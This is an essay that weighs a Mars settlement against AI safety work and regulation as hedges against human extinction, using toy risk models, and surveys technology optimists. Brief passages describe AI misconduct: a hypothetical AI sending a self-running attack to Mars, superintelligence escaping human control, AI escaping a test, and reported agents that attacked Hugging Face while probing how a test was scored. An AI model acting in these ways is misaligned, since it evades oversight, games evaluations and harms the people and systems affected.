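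There is a good case that a six-month journey to Mars would act as a quarantine. Influenza or smallpox aboard a ship would become obvious before it arrived. If ships leave in groups every 26 months, none would be on its way to Mars for about 20 of those months, so many outbreaks would begin with no ship to carry them. The quarantine would fail against an infection that stays hidden for years, as HIV can, and someone designing a weapon might choose that property. The settlers would also have to be able to turn a ship away, which they could not do if they needed its cargo.

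The signal delay is much less useful, because a warning travels no faster than the attack. If an AI on Earth sends a malicious program to Mars at noon and somebody notices an hour later, the warning will arrive an hour after the program, whether the distance is 4 light minutes or 20. Distance helps only if people on Earth see trouble before the AI attacks Mars, or if the attack needs many exchanges with its target. Each exchange would take 8 to 40 minutes, so 1,000 would take between five and a half days and four weeks. An AI could avoid this delay by sending a program that works on its own.

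The settlers could refuse to run any software from Earth, but they would then have to write and repair all their own software. Even that would not stop an AI that had defeated everybody on Earth and had years to build rockets. Life.ru's *Запасной план для цивилизации* (2026) reports Musk's own warning that AI may exceed the combined intelligence of all people and escape their control. Such an AI could probably reach a few hundred settlers under a dome without difficulty. A settlement would be more likely to survive a less capable AI, or one that harmed people on Earth by accident and had no reason to pursue the rest.

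### New weapons and new enemies

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make the disasters it is meant to protect against more likely. He points out that rocketry has already produced the ballistic missile, which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. Large-scale settlement would need ships and engines powerful enough to move asteroids, and anyone able to deflect an asteroid from the Earth could also direct one at it. Sagan himself had warned of this danger in 1994. A rock 300 metres across, striking at 20 kilometres per second, would release about 1,700 megatons, more than 30 times the energy of the largest bomb ever tested.

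Deudney also expects space colonies to seek independence, as colonies on Earth did, and to become Earth's rivals. He would limit space activity to uses that serve people on Earth, such as monitoring the climate and controlling weapons, and would give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future.

The philosopher Émile Torres took the argument further in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*. As people spread out, Torres argues, they would develop different bodies, beliefs and political systems, and would understand each other less. No central government could keep the peace over distances that messages take years to cross. Deterrence would be unreliable because a victim might not know who had attacked, and each side would fear the other would strike first. Torres concludes that people should delay settling space because it could bring almost constant war and suffering on an enormous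 scale.

Much of this concerns settlements around other stars. Mars is close enough for signals to arrive in minutes, and Martians living in pressurised buildings would have strong reasons not to start a war. Wars between some worlds would also leave others alive, so extinction might still be less likely in a dangerous future with many settlements than in a peaceful one on a single planet. Torres replies that survival is not all that matters if most survivors lead terrible lives.

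Deudney's objection is harder to answer, because the settlement that would protect humanity best is also the one he has most reason to fear. A base that depends on supplies from Earth can't threaten it, but would provide no protection if those supplies stopped. A settlement with its own mines, factories and spacecraft could survive a catastrophe on Earth, but it could also go to war with Earth. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a war. It might be small, but the settlement only makes humanity safer if the risk it adds is smaller than the risk it removes, and the risk from asteroids is very low.

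Conflict could also begin long before a Martian state existed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Mars Attacks* (2025) warns that Musk's plans could disrupt international cooperation and the effort to treat space as a commons that belongs to everyone.

### Refuges on a damaged Earth

Mars is a poor place to shelter from a catastrophe on Earth. Xataka On's *An Astrophysicist Challenges Musk's Mars Colonization Plans* presents the argument that Earth would be more habitable than Mars even after a terrible catastrophe. Earth's soil would still contain organic matter, and parts of the ocean could support life. Martian soil contains perchlorates, salts that are poisonous to people and make farming difficult.

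The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith reach a similar conclusion in their 2023 book *A City on Mars*. Nobody has studied a human pregnancy in space, or knows whether Martian gravity, 38% of the Earth's, is enough for children to grow up healthy. Closed habitats have a poor record too. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a large glass complex in Arizona, for two years. They went hungry, and the oxygen fell so low that their support team had to pump more in from outside, which nobody could do on Mars. The Weinersmiths favour decades of research first, and then a large settlement if the results are good. The columnist Michael Hiltzik argues more bluntly in *Elon Musk's dumbest idea is to send human colonists to Mars* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) that human ingenuity can't yet overcome many of the obstacles. These objections are mainly about the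 present, so they show that a settlement would come late, but not that it could never work.

A refuge on Earth could be ready sooner than a settlement in space and would almost certainly cost less. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, a 2015 paper by Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra, uses the term "surface-independent" for a refuge whose occupants can live without anything from the Earth's surface, whether it is underground, underwater or in space. People underground would have normal gravity, protection from radiation and rock to seal them in. They could walk out when the danger had passed, whereas settlers on Mars would need spacecraft to return to Earth.

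Surviving some catastrophes would not require a bunker. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship in and lost about a fifth of its people.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead doubts that even refuges on Earth would add much. In a paper published the same year, he argued that most catastrophes would either leave enough survivors without a refuge or be so severe that a refuge would not help. A disaster that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million, many with useful skills and with abandoned supplies to live on. Submarine crews and remote communities already have some of the isolation a refuge would provide. A refuge would prevent extinction only if a disaster killed practically everyone outside but spared the people inside, or left survivors outside who could not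 recover alone.

Beckstead's argument applies to Mars as well, though less strongly. Martian settlers could survive some events that would kill people in a bunker, such as the impact of an unusually large comet. Their isolation would also be more dependable, because people in a bunker may open the door too early or desperate outsiders may force it, whereas Mars is hard to reach from Earth. Settlers would also have reasons to maintain their town in quiet times, while a government may stop paying for a bunker after 30 years without a catastrophe. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, takes the reasonable middle position that space refuges "are not crazy" but may not be the best use of the money.

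### Would it be wrong to go?

The philosopher Ian Stoner argued in 2017 that people ought not to colonise Mars. Settlers would bring microbes and disturb the ground, which might destroy evidence of whether Mars ever had life. He thinks there is a duty to preserve objects of scientific interest unless a weightier reason overrides it, and he found no such reason for colonising Mars. Joseph Gottlieb replied in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019). He left open whether Stoner's duty exists, but argued that lowering the risk of human extinction would be weighty enough to override it. He concluded only that Stoner has not shown settlement to be wrong, which doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to settle Mars.

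One reply is that a good purpose excuses the damage only if nothing less destructive would achieve it. If bunkers would protect people from the same dangers, the risk of extinction is no reason to contaminate Mars. Gottlieb's argument therefore depends on Mars providing more protection than bunkers would. Deudney and Torres could also accept his premise but reach the opposite conclusion, because if settlement raises the risk of extinction, concern for survival is a reason not to go. The first settlers would also contaminate Mars when they arrived, but the settlement might not start protecting humanity for another century, so scientists could reasonably ask to search for life first.

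Gottlieb also considers how people discount benefits far in the future. If a government values each year's benefits 3% less than the previous year's, £1 of benefit in 200 years is worth about a quarter of a penny today, and hardly any settlement would seem worth its cost. Many philosophers reject such discounting when lives are at stake, since a death in 200 years is as bad for the person who dies as a death today.

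Practical Ethics also discusses an article whose author thought that hiding from extinction was ignoble and that the best and brightest should share the Earth's risks. But life in a settlement would hardly be comfortable. Salotti suggests that settlers might give up three to five years of life expectancy to have windows, because full protection from radiation would mean living under metres of soil.

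### What has happened so far

Nobody has been to Mars, and the longest stay on the Moon was about three days, in December 1972. By late July 2026, SpaceX had made 13 test flights of Starship, the rocket it intends to use for both, but no Starship had landed on either. The landing dates are only announcements, and earlier ones have been missed. The recent dates in the table come from Basenor's *Musk*, a blog post from early 2026 that cites Space.com.

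| Step | Musk's plan in 2017 | Dates reported in early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First uncrewed Starships to Mars | 2022 | 2026 |
| First people to Mars | 2024 | About 2028 |
| Work begins on a Martian city | No firm date | 2031 to 2033 |

A ship that misses the opportunity to launch to Mars around the end of 2026 has to wait until about the end of 2028. These delays are errors in predicting arrival dates, and they matter more for insurance against catastrophe than for exploration, since an expedition that arrives ten years late can still explore. Even if SpaceX kept to the new dates, a city begun in the early 2030s would depend on deliveries from Earth for a long time, and nobody has shown how to end that dependence.

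Musk has also proposed sending knowledge ahead of people. In an interview published on 1 December 2026, he told the journalist Liel Leibovitz that people should store as much of the Earth's knowledge as possible on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. El Cronista's *Elon Musk quiere construir una “biblioteca” fuera de la Tierra* identifies the interview as the first episode of *God Coded*, a series from Tablet Studios. According to Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge*, Musk fears a new dark age like the one he thinks followed the fall of Rome, when Europe lost the ability to build things such as aqueducts. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports that he also suggested humans, who are resilient on Earth, could be a safeguard if advanced digital systems proved fragile.

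The archive is only an idea so far. Infobae's *Elon Musk propone guardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) describes text that a laser would engrave on stone or another durable material, but reports no launch date, budget or official mission. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk imagine une stratégie pour préserver le savoir de l’humanité* (2026) describes similar efforts by the Arch Mission Foundation, which helped put a copy of the English Wikipedia into orbit in 2018. The next year, the foundation sent a library of about 30 million pages to the Moon on an Israeli lander, which crashed.

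An archive on the Moon is much cheaper than a settlement and needs no air, but it can't repopulate the Earth. Survivors who had forgotten how to make steel could not reach it, and would get more use from engraved copies in caves and mountains on every continent. By the time they had rebuilt a space programme and could retrieve the lunar copy, they would have rediscovered much of what was in it.

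## Are space programmes and AI safety work complementary hedges?

A settlement on Mars would protect people less against AI than against most other dangers, and it would probably come late. Garrett still recommends settling other planets as a defence against AI, alongside regulation. He thinks this would keep some people out of AI's reach and, if AI destroyed one planet or outpost, let people on the others learn from the failure. Researchers could also study advanced AI in isolated places in space without immediately putting everyone at risk.

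To learn from another planet's failure, survivors need evidence of what went wrong. Investigators of the Comet airliner crashes had wreckage to examine, but settlers on Mars might know only that messages from Earth had stopped. They would also need different AI systems, because a town running the same software as Earth might fail in the same way on the same day.

The idea of a remote test site has other problems. ScienceAlert's article on Garrett's paper describes a hypothetical AI on an asteroid or dwarf planet, without the resources to escape. Such a site would need no settlers, so it supports the case for a space programme but not for a city on Mars. Researchers would also want to see the results, and the radio link used to send them to Earth could also transmit a program.

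Letting each planet run its own experiments could even increase the danger. Suppose two planets each develop AI, and each has a chance q of causing a disaster that kills its own population. If only one planet has such a disaster, there is a chance s that it spreads to the other. The chance of losing everybody is then

q² + 2q(1 − q)s

The first term covers separate disasters on both planets, and the second covers a disaster on one planet that spreads to the other. With q at 10%, the total extinction risk is 1% if disasters never spread and 19% if they always do, compared with 10% for a single planet. The risks for one planet and two are equal when s = ½, whatever the value of q. A second planet with its own AI projects therefore makes extinction less likely only if an AI disaster would usually stay where it began, or if the settlers were much more careful than people on Earth.

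### Would AI follow people to Mars?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reportedly raised this problem with Musk at SpaceX's rocket factory, soon after they met in 2012. In one of two versions of the story, from a 2017 Vanity Fair article that Taylor quotes in a commentary, Musk said that settling other planets was the most important project in the world, and Hassabis replied that developing superintelligence was. Musk answered that one reason to settle Mars was to have a refuge if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis said that AI would follow people there.

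In Gizmodo's retelling of the New York Times version, Musk spoke of escaping overpopulation and other dangers, and Hassabis was the one who brought up AI. He said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. Musk had not thought of this and was briefly speechless. He invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

The two accounts differ on whether Musk already saw Mars as a refuge from AI, and neither is evidence of what an AI would do. According to Vanity Fair, Musk says that in some scenarios AI would not follow people to Mars. He may be right if the disaster was an accident. But a reader of Centauri Dreams commented that machines can withstand greater acceleration than people, so a superintelligent AI could reach a colony first.

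Settlers would probably take AI with them, so it might not have to follow them. A few hundred people running a water plant, a power station and a hospital would want as much automation as they could get. Garrett himself expects AI to be "a key tool" in the breakthroughs needed to settle space, which he finds ironic.

Most of the other difficulties with his plan also come from his own paper. Besides expecting AI to outpace spaceflight, he doubts that regulation can work, partly because AI research is decentralised and done by a huge community spread across almost every field. Settling space would not make regulation easier, since he also lists governing several planets as an unsolved problem. In his abstract he calls for both regulation and settlement, but his closing recommendations cover only regulation.

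Centauri Dreams draws the opposite conclusion from the slow pace of spaceflight, calling AI "all the more reason" to support a healthy space programme as insurance. That is reasonable if extra effort could make a settlement ready in time. Otherwise, the slow pace is a reason to put that effort into AI safety work.

### Two meanings of "complementary"

Two measures can be complementary because they cover different dangers, as a smoke alarm and a door lock do. They can also be complementary in a stronger sense, where having one makes the other more valuable, as with a lock and its key. A smoke alarm and a door lock are complementary only in the first sense.

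Space settlement and AI safety work are complementary in the first sense, since safety work does nothing about asteroids. It is less clear whether they are complementary in the second sense. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and all other dangers together have a 2% chance. Safety work would halve the risk from AI. A settlement has a 20% chance of being ready when disaster strikes. If it is ready, it has a 10% chance of surviving an AI disaster and an 80% chance of surviving any other disaster.

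The settlement therefore prevents extinction in only 2% of AI disasters (0.2 × 0.1) and 16% of the others (0.2 × 0.8).

| | Risk from AI | Risk from other dangers | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| Settlement only | 9.8% | 1.68% | 11.3% |
| Safety work only | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |
| Both | 4.9% | 1.68% | 6.5% |

The totals assume that the two risks are independent. The first, for example, is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98.

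Doing both gives the lowest risk, but in this example each measure makes the other slightly less valuable. The settlement removes 0.48 percentage points of risk by itself but only 0.40 once safety work is done, because fewer AI disasters are left to survive. Likewise, safety work removes 4.90 points by itself and 4.82 alongside a settlement.

Under these assumptions, safety work also removes about ten times as much risk as the settlement, but other assumptions can reverse that result.

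| Change to the example | Removed by settlement alone | Removed by safety work alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Settlement certain to be ready | 2.4 points | 4.9 points |
| Settlement certain to be ready, and survives half of AI disasters | 6.4 points | 4.9 points |
| Safety work reduces AI risk by 2%, not by half | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| AI risk is 0.5%, not 10% | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

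Unless safety work hardly helps or AI was never very dangerous, the settlement matters more than safety work only if it is ready in time and has a good chance of surviving AI. Hassabis disputed the last point. With the other numbers unchanged, the settlement matters more if safety work reduces AI risk by less than about 5%. Someone who shares Garrett's doubts about regulation might therefore favour settlement, but his doubts about the pace of spaceflight count against it.

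The example counts only extinction, so if AI killed eight billion people and left 1,000 alive on Mars, that would count as a success for the settlement in the table. Safety work that prevented the disaster would also have saved the eight billion. Anyone who cares about those deaths for their own sake has a further reason to put safety work first.

### Which comes first?

The example assumes that either AI or the settlement could arrive first. If dangerous AI comes first, there will be no settlement to protect anyone from it, and whether people survive to build one will depend on safety work.

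This makes the two complementary in the stronger sense. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the arrival of AI, or 95% with safety work. If it survives, it lasts another 1,000 years on average on one planet, or 4,000 if it settles a second, as in the earlier example of two planets that can resettle each other. Safety work then adds 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 years to humanity's expected future without a settlement, and 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 years with one. Similarly, the settlement adds 0.90 × 3,000 = 2,700 years without safety work, and 0.95 × 3,000 = 2,850 years with it.

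Here the settlement adds far more years than safety work does, but only if people first survive AI, so these figures don't mean that a government should build the settlement first. They also depend on the assumptions that the settlement appears as soon as the danger from AI has passed and that AI does not change the later risks. A trustworthy AI might help people build a settlement on Mars within a few years. It might also find cheaper ways to stop asteroids and pandemics, which would make the settlement matter less.

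Musk's own statements imply that advanced AI will arrive before his Martian city. While arguing for a merger of SpaceX with his car company, Tesla, he said that the world was "pretty much in the superintelligence singularity", according to The Irish Times' *SpaceX and Tesla boards explore potential merger* (2026). He had a reason to exaggerate because he was promoting the merger, but work on the city is reportedly due to start no earlier than 2031.

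Regulation could change the order if it slowed AI. Suppose that, in the invented example, safety rules also delayed dangerous AI enough to raise the settlement's chance of being ready for it from 20% to 60%. The settlement would then remove 0.60 points of risk alongside safety work, compared with 0.48 alone. The increase is small because the settlement would still survive only one AI disaster in ten.

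### Prevention, response and resilience

Engineers often protect a system with several barriers, so that an accident must get past all of them. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply this idea to humanity as a whole. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive, and able to recover, if it does. The probability that a given danger causes extinction is

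p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, p is 1%.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves p. But lowering g by five percentage points, from 50% to 45%, only reduces p to 0.9%, while lowering e by five points reduces p to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise people to ask which probability they can halve the most times with a given budget, rather than which they can lower by the most percentage points. A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For instance, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly be a global catastrophe, so money spent on lowering g would mostly be wasted, and it is better to deflect the asteroid or store food.

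AI safety work is mostly prevention, but some of it is response, such as noticing that an AI system has escaped from a test and shutting it down before it does more damage. In a space programme, a settlement belongs to resilience, while telescopes that find asteroids and spacecraft that deflect them are prevention and don't require a settlement.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also sort dangers by how they might reach the last survivors. They suggest that settlements on other planets could one day guard against "ubiquity" risks, which strike everywhere on Earth at once, such as lethal levels of poison in the atmosphere. They class an AI that deliberately wipes out humanity as an "agency" risk. Unlike an asteroid, an agent can anticipate where survivors will hide and plan for it.

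In the invented example, the settlement reduces e by 2% for AI and 16% for other dangers, while safety work halves the risk from AI in one step. By the halving rule, it would take about 34 successive cuts of 2% to halve a probability, but only four cuts of 16%.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually go to all three layers, because the cheapest improvements in any one of them run out. This supports spending on resilience in general, but only weakly supports settling Mars, because their proposals for resilience also include shelters on Earth. They also leave open in a note whether settling space is desirable overall, since it may create new dangers. They acknowledge that their analysis ignores interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also delay research into a cure.

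### Money, talent and false reassurance

If a single budget had to fund one measure or the other, the settlement in the invented example would be the better choice only if it cost less than about a tenth as much as the safety work. A self-sufficient town on another planet is very unlikely to be that cheap.

In practice, the two seldom compete so directly. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, brought in $11.4 billion of the company's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). Its customers are paying for internet access and would not give the money to AI safety research if SpaceX gave up on Mars. Few specialists in rocket engines or life support could easily switch to that research either. The two compete more for programmers, who can work in both fields, and for money that donors and officials have set aside to prevent extinction.

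An escape plan could also do harm by making people less careful. In the invented example, the settlement's benefit would be cancelled if the prospect of a refuge led AI developers to take risks that raised the danger from AI only slightly, from 10% to just over 10.5%.

It is uncertain whether anyone would be so reassured. Nearly everybody, including most AI developers, would still be on Earth when disaster struck, so they have little reason to relax. Musk has warned about AI for years while promoting his plans for Mars. The science writer Adam Becker argues in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy* that neither those plans nor the giant space stations preferred by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, will work. If he is right, any comfort people take from such plans is false. The reassurance would be more dangerous in a government that could point to its space budget when critics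 asked what it was doing about extinction.

### Rockets and AI in one company

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in a deal that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. Musk's stated reason was that AI needs more power and cooling than the Earth can easily supply. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies* (Isidore, 2026) reports that SpaceX asked for permission to launch a million satellites as solar-powered data centres, and that Musk expected space to become the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. The Decoder calls the idea unproven and suggests that the merger had more to do with the cash needs of xAI, which was spending about $1 billion a month.

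The combined company invests far more in AI than in rockets. Its 2025 capital spending, including xAI's from before the merger, was $12.7 billion on AI, $4.2 billion on Starlink and $3.8 billion on the rocket business. In the first quarter of 2026, AI took $7.72 billion of the $10.1 billion total, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Rocket programmes also have costs beyond capital spending, and TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* puts research and development on Starship at roughly $3 billion in 2025. Even so, a company that presents Mars as insurance for humanity puts most of its investment into a technology that Musk has called a threat. None of these figures measures the company's spending on AI safety.

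Combining the businesses could still help a settlement, because profits from AI could one day pay for ships to Mars. Williams (2026) reports in *SpaceX profit soars as Elon Musk weighs potential merger with Tesla* that SpaceX made a profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with growth in both Starlink and AI. But if the Mars plans come to rely on AI income, the company will have a financial reason to resist any rule that slows AI down, even if the rule would improve safety.

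Both plans also depend on Starship, which SpaceX wants to use for missions to Mars and possibly for launching data centres. Cheaper launches would make a settlement easier to build, but they could also give AI more computing power. A data centre can earn money long before a Martian town can support itself, so AI would be established in space before the first settlers left Earth. It would still depend on Earth, because satellites wear out and their replacements would have to come from factories on the ground.

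## Are transformative technologies mainly engines of progress?

Many people who study or invest in technology doubt that the danger from AI is large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of hedging against it. They expect mostly gains, and they think fear can do harm by keeping useful inventions from people who need them. But they disagree about how soon the gains will come, and even about whether AI is dangerous.

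### Four kinds of optimism

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most general case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, provided they know how. On this view, every evil comes from a lack of knowledge and every problem can be solved, although each solution brings new problems.

Deutsch also gives a reason to expect long-range forecasts to be too gloomy. A forecaster can see problems coming but not their solutions, because anyone who could describe future knowledge in detail would already have it. When Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply, he could not allow for fertilisers that chemists learned to make a century later. Such pessimism would be a systematic error in the opposite direction from Garrett's. However, forecasters can't foresee new problems either, as happened with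 CFCs, and people may not solve a soluble problem in time.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, is more dismissive of the dangers. According to Shin (2023), Andreessen called AI possibly "the most important—and best—thing our civilization has ever created". In an interview that Shin reported later that month, he said he wrote his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He thinks the fear of AI is a moral panic like those that greeted many earlier inventions. He argues that some people who spread it are sincere, while others want regulations that would keep out their competitors. He accepts that criminals will misuse AI, but thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with them.

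Andreessen is right to ask who profits from a warning, but he also profits from reassurance. His main argument, that AI is a machine and so has no wish to kill anybody, may be true, but a machine can do damage without such a wish. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, seem mainly to have been trying to find out how a test was scored.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes what AI could do "if everything goes right". He imagines systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Even these would not transform the world immediately, because progress needs more than intelligence. An air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a brilliant biologist still has to wait for cells to grow.

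Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. One example is CRISPR. Scientists had known about the natural version in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, which suggests to him that the delay came from a lack of insight. He thinks AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, achieving the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because many experiments have to be done one after another.

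Some of Amodei's predictions go beyond this reasoning. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and that AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. He also suggests lifespans could double to 150, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from saving children, which can't be repeated. If half of all people die in infancy and the rest live to 70, life expectancy is about 35. Saving every infant doubles it to 70, even though nobody lives past 70. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would require different methods.

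The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect much slower change. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use them. For example, an AI model may pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

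In slides with the same title, Narayanan recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan also cites figures showing that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI makes those hours 25% more productive. These figures are from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how slowly use begins than of how much people use AI now.

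Kapoor and Narayanan also found that, contrary to widespread predictions, AI had not overwhelmed the 2024 elections with convincing lies. They examined 78 known uses of AI in those elections and judged that 39 were not meant to deceive anyone. Imitating any of the other 39 without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. A list of known cases can't include deceptions that nobody detected, but it counts against those predictions.

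### Where the optimists contradict each other

Deutsch's argument covers technology in general, but the other three make claims about AI that can't all be true.

| | Is AI itself dangerous? | When will the large gains come? | What should people do? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen | No, but criminals can misuse it | Soon, if nobody gets in the way | Build it as fast as possible |
| Amodei | Yes | Within 5 to 10 years of very powerful AI | Reduce the risks so that the gains can follow |
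| Kapoor and Narayanan | Misuse is a real risk, but people can keep control of AI | Over decades | Help society adapt and withstand harm |

Andreessen and Amodei both expect enormous benefits, but Amodei thinks the risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a good future. He believes most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks. His later essay, a follow-up according to Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers and how to reduce them without losing the benefits. Deutsch's principle also fits Amodei better than Andreessen. If people solve problems by acquiring knowledge, somebody has to find the problems first, as safety researchers do.

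Amodei disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about speed. A government that spends 30 years retraining workers and rewriting laws will do well if AI spreads as electricity did, but will be far too slow if Amodei is right. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even self-improving AI would face obstacles outside its own design, such as regulation and the need for real-world trials. But they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI can improve itself.

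The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI might have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike any earlier technology. This is a fair criticism of any argument that relies only on the slow start. Kapoor and Narayanan also rely on the obstacles themselves, but some dangers aren't subject to them. As they acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator before using AI to do harm. The journalist Derek Thompson therefore rejects their view of the dangers, though he accepts their view of jobs, since American unemployment was still below 5% in the spring of 2026.

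Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that find security flaws far faster than any unaided person have been freely available for years and have become an important part of computer security. But they also point out that early internet attacks caught defenders badly unprepared, and that teenagers brought down major websites. They expect the transition to AI to be rough too unless governments help protect schools, hospitals and power grids.

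In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a scenario for the years up to 2026. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong, even in direction. Kokotajlo conceded this. He is only one forecaster, but the result agrees with Wise's finding from older forecasts that a technology's effects are harder to predict than the technology itself.

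### Why the gains come late

A general-purpose technology raises output by making many kinds of work cheaper and by leading to further inventions. At first it does so in only a small part of the economy. If a technology doubles productivity in industries that produce 2% of a country's output, total output rises by only about 2%. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were still small (reported in IMF, 2025).

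Electrification shows the other cause of delay, the need to reorganise work. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected them to each machine. The layout had to follow the shafts, and the whole system often had to run even when only a few machines were in use.

The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. Many factory owners then replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, so that it could draw power directly (Perez, 2024). Managers could then arrange machines in the order that work moved through the factory, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others.

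The economic historian Paul David described the electrification of American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied about 5% of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and just over half by 1919. Manufacturing productivity grew by roughly 5% a year in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations. Factory owners had reason to wait, because a well-built steam factory might have many years of use left, and replacing it early could cost more than electricity would save.

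Someone who judged electricity by factory output in 1900 would have badly underestimated it. But this example supports patience only with technologies that eventually succeed, a weakness it shares with Amara's law. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because a software company can offer a new system to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people don't necessarily use a system once it's available. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day.

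### Children, smallpox and bread

The strongest historical evidence for optimism is the fall in child mortality. Our World in Data estimates that about 43% of the world's children died before the age of five in 1800. By 2022 the figure was about 3.7%. At the 1800 rate, roughly 57 million of the children born in 2022 would die before the age of five, compared with about five million at the 2022 rate. Vaccines, antibiotics and clean water explain much of the improvement, but so do higher incomes, better-educated parents and competent governments.

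Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its vaccination campaign, the disease was still killing about two million a year. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Few technologies have done as much good as the smallpox vaccine with so little harm. However, the Soviet Union later produced smallpox virus as a weapon, which was more dangerous because countries had stopped vaccinating.

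Fertiliser has a more mixed record. In the early twentieth century, the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which gave farmers an almost unlimited source of fertiliser. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that this fertiliser fed about 48% of the world's population. Germany also used the process to make explosives during the First World War, and fertiliser that runs off fields now kills fish in rivers and coastal waters.

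Like the famous failures, famous successes such as smallpox eradication and fertiliser may not be typical. Child mortality rates are better evidence because they cover all children, including those saved by vaccines and those killed by a technology's side effects. By this measure, the gains have greatly outweighed the losses so far.

### How much do inventors keep?

Optimists have another reason to think that societies have too little new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of an innovation's value goes to the innovator. He compared the extra profits companies earned from innovation with the total gains from rising productivity in American business between 1948 and 2001. Innovators kept about 2.2% of these gains, and almost all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

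If an invention is worth £100 million to society, its developer can expect to earn about £2.2 million at that rate. If the invention costs £5 million to develop, no company that cares only about profit will pay for it, even though society would get back 20 times the cost. Private investors will therefore pass over many worthwhile inventions.

This is an argument about incentives, so it doesn't show that people expect too little from technology. A government can know what an invention is worth and still not fund it. Nordhaus's figure is also an average, and some developers capture much more than 2.2% of the value of their inventions. It covers only innovations that had already raised productivity, and it depends on how one separates ordinary profits from those due to innovation.

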